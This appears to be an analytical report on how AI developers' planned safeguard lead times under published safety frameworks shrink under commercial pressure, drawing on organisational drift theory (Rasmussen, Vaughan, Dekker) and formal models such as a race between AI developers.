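# How planned lead times for AI safeguards shrink under commercial and competitive pressure

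## What a safeguard lead time is and how it can shrink

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests its models for them and what it will do when a model has one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that came up with the idea of such frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

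Frameworks rest mostly on commitments that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability (the capability threshold), the developer puts a stronger set of protections in place (the safeguard standard). Developers plan to meet the standard some time before a model reaches the threshold. As a release approaches, launch dates, costs and rivals put pressure on that extra time, and it can shrink without anyone openly deciding to give it up.

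OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates both halves. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI requires protections against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users or limiting access to trusted users. It also requires security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, even if it doesn't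 plan to release the model.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that such a policy lets a developer go ahead if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold but adequate safeguards are in place. A developer who badly wants to go ahead can therefore argue about where the threshold lies and what counts as adequate.

### Why the work has to start early

Safeguards take time to put in place, so a developer that waits until a test finds a dangerous capability won't have them ready. To protect a model's weights, for example, a developer may have to limit who can access them, move the model into restricted computing environments and set up an approval process for access. OpenAI promised to forecast dangerous capabilities for this reason in its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and gave hardened security as an example of a measure that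 needs "adequate lead time to implement".

The safeguard lead time is the time a developer needs to build, test and put in place the safeguards a threshold requires. Sometimes it also includes the time needed to work out what those safeguards are. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards that would meet its Critical standard, and its policy for that level was to halt further development until it had.

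The lead time for a safeguard can start with a forecast. OpenAI commits to begin work once a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar provision, reproduced by METR, under which signatories must act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. In both cases, someone inside the company makes the forecast.

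A shorter lead time may matter little if the developer is willing to halt when the threshold comes first and wait for the safeguards to catch up. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. But stopping is expensive, and in 2023 OpenAI described a pause as a last resort. In August 2026, having concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The prospect of such costs and delays gives a developer a strong motive to conclude that the threshold is still some way off.

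It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one, so they applied the stronger safeguards. This precautionary activation is a sensible response to unclear test results, but it only works if the developer already has safeguards to activate.

Starting very early also takes staff from other projects and may prepare for the wrong threat. So developers settle for a limited buffer, in time or capability, between the safeguards being ready and a model reaching the threshold. The margin is what remains of that buffer at any moment.

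### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer expects a model to reach a threshold in month 24 of its plan. The safeguards take 9 months, and the developer wants a buffer of 6. Counting back from month 24, the safeguards have to be ready in month 18, and work has to start in month 9. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. They come from no developer's plan.)

Six months sounds comfortable. Whether it is depends on how good the forecast is. Assume that forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 4 months, so that about two times in three the threshold arrives within 4 months of month 24. The safeguards lose the race if the threshold arrives early by more than the buffer. Writing *b* for the buffer in months and Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, the chance of this is

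Φ(−*b*/4).

A 6-month buffer is one and a half standard deviations, which leaves about a 7% chance that the safeguards will not be ready in time. The table shows how that chance changes as the developer shortens the buffer two months at a time.

| Buffer | Safeguards ready | Chance the threshold arrives first | Added by the last concession | Average time without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
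| 6 months | Month 18 | 7% | – | 4 days |
| 4 months | Month 20 | 16% | 9 points | 10 days |
| 2 months | Month 22 | 31% | 15 points | 24 days |
| None | Month 24 | 50% | 19 points | 49 days |

(The last column averages over all outcomes, including the ones where the safeguards win, and supposes that the developer does not halt.)

As a developer gives up more of its lead time, each month conceded adds more risk. The first month adds about 4 percentage points and the sixth about 10, because the first cuts come from the thin tail of the bell curve and later ones come from closer to its peak. Anyone negotiating a schedule who judges later concessions by the early ones will therefore underestimate the risk they add.

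These risk estimates assume that the threshold is equally likely to arrive early or late, which may be optimistic. If it arrives two months before the forecast date on average, a 6-month buffer protects no better than a 4-month one, and the risk is 16% from the outset. Safeguard work can also overrun. If its duration has an independent standard deviation of 3 months, the combined standard deviation is 5 months (the square root of 4² + 3²), and the risk with a full buffer rises from 7% to about 12%. Whatever the exact percentages, each successive cut of the same size to the buffer adds more risk than the last, provided the error curve has a single peak and the safeguards are due before the most likely arrival date.

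A developer can also measure its buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and serves as a rough scale of capability. Faster progress then shortens the buffer even if nobody decides to shorten it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a doubled pace of progress with an example in which effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal 9-fold. At that pace, a threefold buffer would last three months instead of six, while nine months of engineering work would take just as long as before. To keep the full 15 months for engineering and buffer, the developer would have to start work when its models were 243-fold short of the threshold, rather than about 16-fold.

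### Five routes of erosion

Erosion is a loss of margin that no new evidence about the risk or the safeguards justifies. It can happen by five routes.

The simplest way to lose lead time is to start late. If engineers stay on a product launch and the safeguard work begins in month 13 instead of month 9, it finishes in month 22, which cuts the buffer to 2 months and raises the risk to 31%. The developer may not have broken any written rule, since people can honestly disagree about when a system begins to "appear likely" to cross a threshold. Lost months are hard to recover without cutting something else, so a late start tends to lead to the other ways of losing lead time.

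Redefining the threshold preserves the buffer only on paper. Suppose that in month 8 the developer raises the threshold so that a model must be more capable to reach it, and the expected date moves from month 24 to month 28. Work on the safeguards can now begin in month 13, and the plan still shows a 6-month buffer and a 7% risk. But the model's abilities are still expected on the old schedule. The safeguards are only 2 months ahead of the capability that originally worried the developer, and the risk is 31%, the same as if the team had started late.

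Narrowing the standard reduces the work needed to meet it. If a developer drops the slowest protection, perhaps the defence against theft by insiders, 9 months of work may become 5. Starting in month 9, the team finishes in month 14, ten months ahead of the threshold, and the formula gives a risk below 1%. The plan looks safer than before, but the formula only covers the risk that the threshold is reached before the remaining safeguards are ready. However early those are ready, an insider who wants to steal the weights meets less resistance than under the original standard.

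Developers test a model to learn how close it is to the threshold, and they test safeguards to learn whether they work. Shortening either kind of testing can hurt. Less testing of the model makes the forecast less accurate. If the standard deviation of the forecast error rises from 4 months to 6, an unchanged 6-month buffer has a 16% risk of being too short. The forecast will probably also place the threshold too late, since METR warns that evaluators who make no dedicated effort to draw out a model's abilities may significantly underestimate them. Less testing of the safeguards saves time but leaves the developer unsure how strong they are. Quick tests can still be good. OpenAI adopted automated evaluations because it was releasing models more often, and it supplements them with slower "deep dives" by experts. Dropping the deep dives and relying on the quick tests alone would reduce the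 safety margin.

Declaring safeguards ready early doesn't change any date in the plan. The developer records the safeguards as finished in month 18, though the last parts will not work until month 22, so the recorded risk is 7% but the actual risk is 31%. OpenAI has a procedure that should make this harder. Staff compile a report on how well each safeguard works and on its known limitations, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But "sufficiently" is a matter of judgment, so a tired committee facing a launch date could still approve safeguards that aren't ready.

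A real plan would more likely suffer several small losses than one big one. Suppose the team starts one month late, less thorough testing raises the standard deviation from 4 months to 5, and a manager declares readiness one month early. The true buffer is then 4 months and the risk is 21%, three times what the developer planned for, although nobody approved the increase. Safety researchers call this gradual slide "drift", a pattern they know from the work of Jens Rasmussen and Diane Vaughan on other industries.

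Outsiders can detect a redefined threshold or a narrowed standard by comparing published versions of a framework. But the published text doesn't change when a developer starts work on a safeguard late, shortens a test or declares the safeguard ready early. Outsiders learn of this mainly when employees talk or the developer reports it.

### Telling erosion from justified revision

Developers are right to revise their frameworks, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. A moved threshold therefore proves little on its own. Four questions help to separate erosion from a revision that the facts support:

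1. Did new evidence prompt the change?
2. Did the developer make it before or after it knew the model's results?
3. Did someone outside the release decision approve it?
4. Did the developer replace the protection that was lost?

New evidence can point toward weaker safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allowed for this with some capabilities for which the company had not yet set a threshold. Anthropic wrote that by the time a model had them, evidence might show that the stricter standard was unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a useful procedural test by requiring a team that wanted to change the framework to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against the change. Arguments about rivals are a harder case. Anthropic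 justifies its move away from unconditional commitments by a collective action problem, in which a developer that pauses alone lets those with the weakest protections set the pace. This may be correct as strategy, but it is not evidence that a model is less dangerous or a safeguard stronger, and Anthropic itself says that the situation has not yet arisen.

Timing matters because a developer that already knows a model's score can see which threshold would let the model pass. OpenAI guards against this in part by fixing in advance the scores that indicate a threshold may have been reached, though the final decision also rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Sometimes results show that a test was bad. For example, a model might do very well on a written exam about laboratory methods but be no use to a novice working in a lab. A developer can therefore be right to move a threshold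 after seeing the results, but it should have to show why it could not have known earlier that the old threshold was wrong.

Outside approval is less common than it appears from the organisation charts. In OpenAI's 2023 arrangement, the leadership appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group, made the final decision and could act without the group's participation. Only the board could reverse that decision. Approval by the advisory group alone would therefore be a weak answer to the third question, and board approval would be better. Bengio and colleagues also found few external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standardised audits.

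A substitute safeguard has to block the same path to harm as the one it replaces. Better refusals do not make up for weaker security if a thief can retrain the stolen model to stop refusing. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause allows it to relax safeguards when a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, then judge that relaxing does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These are real constraints, but the last one compares OpenAI's safeguards with the rival's, so a developer could satisfy it while ending up well below its own earlier standard.

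The answers to these questions do not add up to a score. Suppose the developer in the worked timeline raises its threshold in month 20. This looks like revision if a study it commissioned in month 8 has just shown that the old threshold measured the wrong thing, and the board approved the change before anyone tested the new model. If the test results came in month 19 and the launch is in month 21, the same change looks like erosion, and the developer would need very good evidence to show otherwise.

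A developer might also admit that it cannot keep a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not follow in practice. That is a good argument for announcing a retreat, because other people can then plan around it. But the announcement does not restore the margin, and without new evidence about the risk or the safeguards, the loss still counts as erosion.

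## Theories of organisational drift

Decades before any AI developer had a safety framework, safety researchers were studying how organisations lose their safety margins. Three of them produced the theories most relevant to this report. Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial plants at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gradually traced the causes of accidents from the control room up to managers and legislators. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, studied the American space agency NASA after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Sidney Dekker, who researches aviation safety, drew on both. None of them was writing about AI, so applying their theories to safeguard lead times is reasoning by analogy.

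### Rasmussen's boundaries and gradients

After an accident, investigators can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, thought this explained very little, because people at work never follow rules to the letter, even on days without accidents. Whoever writes an instruction can't foresee every circumstance, and usually has one task in mind when the worker has several to do. Following every rule slows work so much that civil servants use it as a way to strike without walking out.

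Rasmussen therefore modelled the conditions that shape people's behaviour instead of their separate acts. His model can be drawn as a map on which each point is a way of doing the job, with a particular number of staff, number of checks and amount of time. Three boundaries enclose the usable part of the map. Past the first, the work costs so much that the organisation fails economically. Past the second, the workload is more than the staff will accept. Past the third, the limit of safe operation, people may lose control of the hazard they are handling.

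Within these boundaries, people have some freedom to experiment with how they work. Rasmussen compared their small variations in method to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Random variation alone would not move work in any particular direction, but two gradients do. Managers press for efficiency, which pushes work away from economic failure, and staff look for the easiest way to do things, which pushes it away from the workload limit. Both gradients push work toward the safety boundary, even if nobody intends it. People tend to keep shortcuts that save time and drop precautions that take time.

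Safety campaigns can counter this movement by persuading people to stop at a perceived boundary short of the real one, which leaves room for error. But the pressure for efficiency is constant, so the campaigns have to be continuous too. Rasmussen presented this as a diagram, without equations, so it shows the direction in which work will move but not how fast.

### Why the safety boundary is hard to see

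Managers see costs in the accounts and staff feel the workload, but the limit of safe operation gives no comparable signal. Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, puts much of the blame on "defence in depth", a practice that engineers adopted to make plants safer. They install several independent protections, so that an accident can happen only if all of them fail at once. The drawback is that the plant keeps running normally when one protection fails, so a technician who leaves a backup pump disconnected may not notice the mistake. A driver in Paris at rush hour, by contrast, sees the effect of a mistake immediately and corrects it.

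An invented example shows how much risk can build up in this way. Suppose a plant has four independent protections, each out of order 1% of the time. All four will be down together one hundred-millionth of the time. If staff start taking ten times as long to notice faults, each protection will be out of order 10% of the time, and all four will be down together one ten-thousandth of the time. The risk of losing all four at once has grown ten-thousandfold, while the plant still runs as it did before.

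Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that the four protections fail independently, when a single budget cut can weaken them all. Rasmussen concluded from the court reports on several industrial disasters that the defences had decayed together, rather than failing by coincidence, as people in different departments each tried to save money. None of them could see the whole system, and how far each could safely cut costs depended on what the others had already done.

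An AI developer's safeguards against misuse are layered in the same way. One team may postpone monitoring users because it expects the model to refuse harmful requests, while another relaxes the refusals because it is counting on the monitoring. Neither team would see any immediate effect from its decision.

Adding more margin may not help. Rasmussen cited research showing that drivers with anti-lock brakes adapted their driving in ways that offset the gain in safety, and he expected organisations to use up extra margin similarly. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He also warned against leaving safety to a separate department. A successful one has no visible results, so it is among the first to be cut when money is short.

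### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. A presidential commission had reported schedule pressure and broken rules at NASA, and it looked as though "amoral, calculating managers" had gambled with the crew's lives, she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. To test this, she examined the three most controversial apparent violations in detail and found that all three complied with NASA's rules (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). She abandoned her hypothesis and spent years reconstructing how NASA had made its decisions since 1977.

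Vaughan called the pattern she found the normalization of deviance. Engineers inspect the hardware after a flight and find an anomaly, such as damage to a rubber seal. They treat it as a possible sign of danger, analyse it and conclude that damage of this size is tolerable, so they classify it as an acceptable risk and set a numerical limit. The next flight goes well, and the limit becomes a precedent. When the damage recurs, the engineers only have to check whether it is within the accepted range. When they find slightly worse damage, they judge it against the new limit rather than the original expectation, and the norm widens again.

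NASA repeated this sequence in launch after launch. Managers and engineers made the decisions together, and the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier risk assessments.

Production pressure helps explain why they kept going, although Vaughan doesn't describe managers ordering engineers to cut corners. Engineers learn during their training to expect tight budgets and deadlines, and they come to see compromise between safety, cost and schedule as part of the job. The pressure therefore affects what seems reasonable to them before anybody gives an order. One manager told her that he spent far more of each day on faulty parachutes than on the damaged seals. This fits Rasmussen's cost gradient, because NASA lost an expensive booster at sea if a parachute failed, whereas the damage to the seals had no serious economic consequences.

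NASA also had several safety bodies and a four-tier review before every flight, and everyone involved knew about the damage. Vaughan attributes their failure to intervene to structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals anything. The signals were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with damage. Some of the damage had causes that seemed unlikely to recur, and once damage became common, people treated it as routine. Engineers at the lowest tier of review argued all day over thick packages of charts, but by the top tier the charts had been cut to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. Outside safety inspectors came only occasionally and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

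*Theorizing disaster* gives several reasons for rejecting the idea of a deliberate gamble. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review. The commission was outraged that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a restriction on launching because it thought this meant he had ignored it. NASA also used the words "acceptable risk" on its charts for every part of the shuttle, not only on the booster charts where the commission was shocked to find them. And NASA delayed launches more often than an agency would if it put its schedule above everything else. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay.

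*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) points out that the law relies heavily on punishment to control organisations, on the assumption that people weigh the consequences before they break a rule. The threat of a fine may restrain a manager who knows that the safeguards are inadequate, but it will do less to restrain one who sincerely believes they are adequate and has paperwork that supports this belief.

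Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, disliked this explanation and told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because some people did object on the night before the launch, and others overruled them. NASA could also have stopped flying until it had fixed the seals, and explaining why continuing seemed reasonable does not justify it. Vaughan's theory is more convincing as an explanation of the years before that night, when hardly anyone objected, than as a judgement of who was to blame.

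### Dekker's drift into failure

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker uses "drift into failure" to mean a slow movement toward the edge of safe operation, in small steps, under the pressure of scarcity and competition. Much of this comes from Rasmussen and Vaughan, but Dekker adds an explanation of why experience fails to correct the drift. An organisation can immediately measure what it saves by skipping a check, but not how much safety it has given up. If nothing goes wrong, people conclude that the check was unnecessary, though they may just have been lucky. Each success then becomes the starting point for the next small step.

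Dekker also argues that the bodies meant to protect a system can help it to drift. His main example is a part in the tail of an airliner that mechanics had to grease every 300 to 350 flight hours when the design was new. By the time the part failed in 2000, the interval had risen to about 2,550 hours. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators had shaped the maintenance guidance throughout, and he found no broken rule. One increase, from 700 hours to 1,000, happened because planners lengthened the interval between the general inspections to which the greasing was tied. An AI developer could lose margin in the same way if it tests its safeguards before every major release and then starts to call more of its releases minor. It would test less often without having changed its rule about testing.

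The definition of an incident changes as norms change. Before 1985, the airline might have treated it as an incident if mechanics went more than 2,500 flight hours without measuring the wear on that part. By 1996, its approved interval between measurements was about 9,550 hours. Going that long no longer counted as an incident, so even a company whose staff reported every incident candidly would have received no warning.

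Dekker's theory also depends less on a settled norm than Vaughan's does. He argues that when a technology is new, nobody yet knows what the right standard is, and people negotiate it as they gain experience. Within a year, the part in the tail began to wear faster than its designers had predicted. The standards had to change, but the same process that improved them could also make them worse.

### What the theories predict for lead times

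If Rasmussen is right, a developer will lose lead time first where safeguard work is expensive or tedious and nobody would notice its absence. It will start safeguard work late, or cut safeguard testing, before it cuts anything its customers can see. Protection against insider theft should suffer more than refusals of harmful requests, because users test refusals every day, whereas a missing access control may go unnoticed until someone steals the weights. A longer buffer would not solve the problem. If slides always show the launch date but never the remaining margin, people will use the spare months for other work.

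A developer that kept its buffer through several releases under growing competition, with no visible limit and nobody constantly defending the buffer, would be evidence against Rasmussen's model. So would one that lost its buffer while it had plenty of money and no close rivals. But the model includes pressures in both directions, so a researcher who already knows the outcome can attribute a shrinking buffer to the push for efficiency or a stable one to the safety campaign. To avoid this, the researcher would have to measure the pressures, and how visible the limit was, before finding out what happened to the buffer.

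Vaughan's theory predicts that staff who loosen a threshold will sincerely believe they are right to do so. Suppose that a new model scores surprisingly well on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The developer's staff investigate, conclude that the test exaggerates the practical help a novice would get, write down their reasons and release the model with its existing safeguards. No harm comes to light. When the next model scores higher, the staff already have those reasons on file, and they compare the new score with the last one they accepted. The developer thus redefines its threshold while following the rules and fully documenting its decisions. The leaders who approve the release may well have read only two pages on a question that their evaluators debated for days.

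Evidence of insincerity would count against this account, such as a message in which a manager admits that the safeguards aren't ready while signing a form saying they are. So would evidence that a developer hid test results from its own safety committee or skipped a required review without requesting an exception. An openly strategic retreat, such as Anthropic's move away from unconditional commitments, also fits the account badly, because the company knew it was giving something up, whatever the merits of its argument about rivals.

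Vaughan also looked for an organisation that does not fit the pattern. Her "negative case" is air traffic control, a system that mostly gets things right (Vaughan, 2024). Controllers also have schedules to keep, which suggests that production pressure alone is not enough to normalise deviance. Her theory therefore describes a common tendency, and a developer that resisted the pressure would refute it only if the other conditions, such as structural secrecy, were also present.

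If Dekker is right, planned lead times will shrink in small steps, each properly approved and each starting from the one before. A reader who compared the fifth version of a safety framework only with the fourth would miss most of the change, and would need to compare it with the first as well. The developer's incident reports would not reveal the change either, because staff would see nothing unusual to report. One large cut, decided after a fierce argument, would not be drift in Dekker's sense. His theory also would not fit a developer whose staff reported more and more problems as lead times shrank.

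These differences affect how to respond to lost lead time. If the main problem is that nobody can see the limit, it may be enough to display the remaining margin next to the launch date. If Vaughan is right, staff may in good faith redefine what the display measures, so the developer also needs reviewers who compare the raw results with the original standard. Penalties are most useful where managers knowingly cut corners.

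### Objections to drift theory

After an accident, every earlier concession looks like a step toward it. Vaughan describes how hindsight misled the Challenger commission, which took testimony from the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch in the final discussion but from none of the eight others who took part. She tried to avoid the same mistake by reconstructing the decisions in the order people made them. But she still picked the case because it ended in disaster. Organisations that make similar concessions and never have an accident don't attract a presidential commission or leave a comparable archive. Dekker writes that all open systems are constantly adrift within their limits. If so, we can't tell from drift alone which of them will fail.

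Vaughan can reply that she also made a prediction. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that her 1996 book ended by warning of another accident, because the same pressures were building up again. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of accepting damage from falling foam. Different people had accepted a different kind of damage than before the Challenger accident, which is evidence that the causes lay in the organisation and not in a few bad managers. This evidence is not conclusive, because she had given no date and named no part, and the shuttle was a dangerous vehicle anyway. She also joined the Columbia investigation and wrote a chapter of its report, so the report's agreement with her theory was not independent confirmation.

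A second objection is that organisations need to adapt. Rasmussen agreed, and wrote that adaptation "neither can, nor should be avoided". He thought that working close to a visible limit could be cheaper, and even safer, than keeping a large fixed margin that people will reduce unpredictably. Dekker's airline at one point measured wear every 2,500 hours, although the manufacturer recommended every 3,600. Moving to 3,600 would have been a sensible saving, but the airline went to 5,000 and then, in further steps, to 9,550. A theory of drift can explain why the airline kept lengthening the interval, but evidence about how fast the part wears is needed to say where it should have stopped. Likewise, the theories can't show that a developer was wrong to shorten a particular safeguard test.

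Rasmussen argued that the way to measure the distance to an invisible boundary depends on the hazard. A construction company can count injuries, and airlines can learn from each crash. Nuclear power stations can't wait for meltdowns, so engineers calculate the risk from a model of the plant. The assumptions behind that calculation, for instance that staff will test the backup systems on time, serve as the boundary, and the operator can check whether they still hold. Rasmussen admitted that finding the boundary for less structured work still required research.

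Catastrophic misuse of AI, like a reactor meltdown, could do too much harm for developers to learn about it by experience, but nobody has a model of it as detailed as an engineer's model of a reactor. A developer can still use part of Rasmussen's method by writing down what its plan assumes, such as a start in month 9, a certain amount of testing and a limit on who can copy the weights, and tracking every departure from those assumptions. It would learn how far it had moved from its plan, but not how close it was to disaster. If the plan was too cautious, some departures would be harmless.

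### Where the parallel with AI is weak

Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance applies only when an organisation abandons a sound standard. NASA's engineers knew that the seals were not supposed to erode, and they could measure the erosion by inspecting used boosters. AI developers have no comparable agreement on how much a model may help a novice with a biological weapon, or on how strong the safeguards have to be. When a developer changes a threshold, it may be abandoning a sound standard or replacing a guess with something better.

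Dekker's idea of negotiated standards fits a young field better, but it makes drift harder to identify because the baseline also moves. A developer's first framework can serve as a baseline, although the developer had little experience when writing it and may have set thresholds in the wrong place. The planned start date of a safeguard, or the tests the developer promised to run, is therefore a firmer reference point than a threshold.

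NASA flew the same basic design repeatedly, so a safe flight was at least some evidence about the next one. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so the predecessor's trouble-free release is weaker evidence that the new model is safe. This gives developers a reason to rely less on precedent, but they may not do so. Frequent releases also let them set new precedents often, so drift that took nearly a decade at NASA could happen much faster at an AI company.

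When executives publicly rewrite a framework, they do so deliberately and often explain why. The theories of drift are likely to be more useful for explaining the choices staff make between rewrites, such as when to start work on a safeguard, how long to test it and when to call it ready.

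## Formal models of pressure on safety margins

Rasmussen's diagram shows which way work tends to move, but not where it stops or what would push it back. A formal model lets anyone calculate the answers from its assumptions, at least for an imaginary organisation. System-dynamics models simulate the pressures inside one organisation, and race models describe developers competing with each other. The economic theory of time inconsistency explains why a developer may break a promise that it was right to make.

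### Simulating Rasmussen's diagram

Morrison and Wears (2017), in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, turned Rasmussen's diagram into a system-dynamics model, a simulation in which quantities raise or lower one another through feedback loops. When the simulated organisation was under pressure to perform better, its idea of acceptable work shifted until the organisation was "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. Morrison and Wears published a journal version in 2021.

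*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes the model and adapts it to shipping companies. The operating point represents how the organisation currently works, and it moves up and down a single scale on which higher means safer. The real safety boundary, where accidents happen, is near the bottom. The marginal boundary, somewhat above it, is the limit the organisation believes it should respect. An efficiency boundary limits how much safety the organisation can sustain. Morrison and Wears use this one boundary for both cost and workload, which Rasmussen treated separately.

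Two feedback loops keep the organisation steady. When the operating point sinks toward the marginal boundary, safety pressure rises and pushes it back up, and when it climbs toward the efficiency boundary, managers worry about cost and push it down. If these were the only loops, the point would settle between the two boundaries.

But both the marginal boundary and the efficiency boundary can move. Work sometimes dips below the marginal boundary, and Nizar and colleagues call this an excursion. If no accident follows, people conclude that this way of working is acceptable and lower the boundary. The operating point is now further from the perceived limit, so safety pressure weakens and the point sinks further. The efficiency boundary moves in a similar way, because an organisation that has managed with less safety comes to expect that level of efficiency, and the pressure for efficiency grows.

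An example with invented numbers shows how this can end. Suppose the real boundary is at 20 and the marginal boundary starts at 40. Each excursion goes 6 points below the marginal boundary, and the organisation lowers that boundary by 3 points after each excursion that ends well. The first five excursions reach 34, 31, 28, 25 and 22 without harm. The sixth reaches 19 and causes an accident, although it goes no further past the current marginal boundary than the first did. If the organisation had kept the marginal boundary at 40, every excursion would have stopped at 34.

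Nizar and colleagues added a loop for workload. Some shipping companies save money by sailing without a third mate, so the remaining crew work longer hours and look for shortcuts, often without telling the managers on shore. The simulation compares managers who don't notice these shortcuts with managers who do and adjust the pressure accordingly. The table gives the average number of accidents over 100 runs.

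| Length of simulation | Managers unaware | Managers aware | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

The table also suggests that the simulated company does most of its drifting in the first year and then stays close to the boundary. Subtracting each row from the next gives almost constant rates after the first year, about 0.9 accidents a year if the managers are unaware and a little over 0.5 if they are aware. Awareness makes the company safer but doesn't bring it back to where it began.

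For an AI developer, this weakly supports telling managers about shortcuts in safeguard work as well as whether the work is on schedule. Nizar and colleagues used no real data, chose the variables on theoretical grounds and tested the model only with extreme scenarios. They were trying to predict a pattern of behaviour, so the 41% cut in accidents is not a forecast for a real company. Morrison and Wears found that their simulations matched the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described. The match shows that the verbal theory is internally consistent, but it is not independent evidence that organisations behave this way, because the model was built from that theory.

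Other researchers have started from real accidents. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* lists seven earlier safety simulations, including Cooke's model of the 1992 explosion at the Westray mine in Nova Scotia. Such a model can show that a set of pressures could have led to the disaster, but other sets might fit a single disaster just as well.

### A race between developers

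Unlike the shipping model, which has no competitors, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish their AIs.

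A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care which of them builds the safe AI, and at 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities differ by much more than they can gain by dropping precautions, so skill matters more than cutting corners.

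Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se* to the team, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

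If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate for being behind. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. This is worth doing only if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the payoff it expects from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without being overtaken. The table gives the results for all three cases, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1.

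| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Own capability, *x* | *x*/*K* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n*+1)*K*) if µ < *K*, otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n*+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)), plus (µ−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ *e* |

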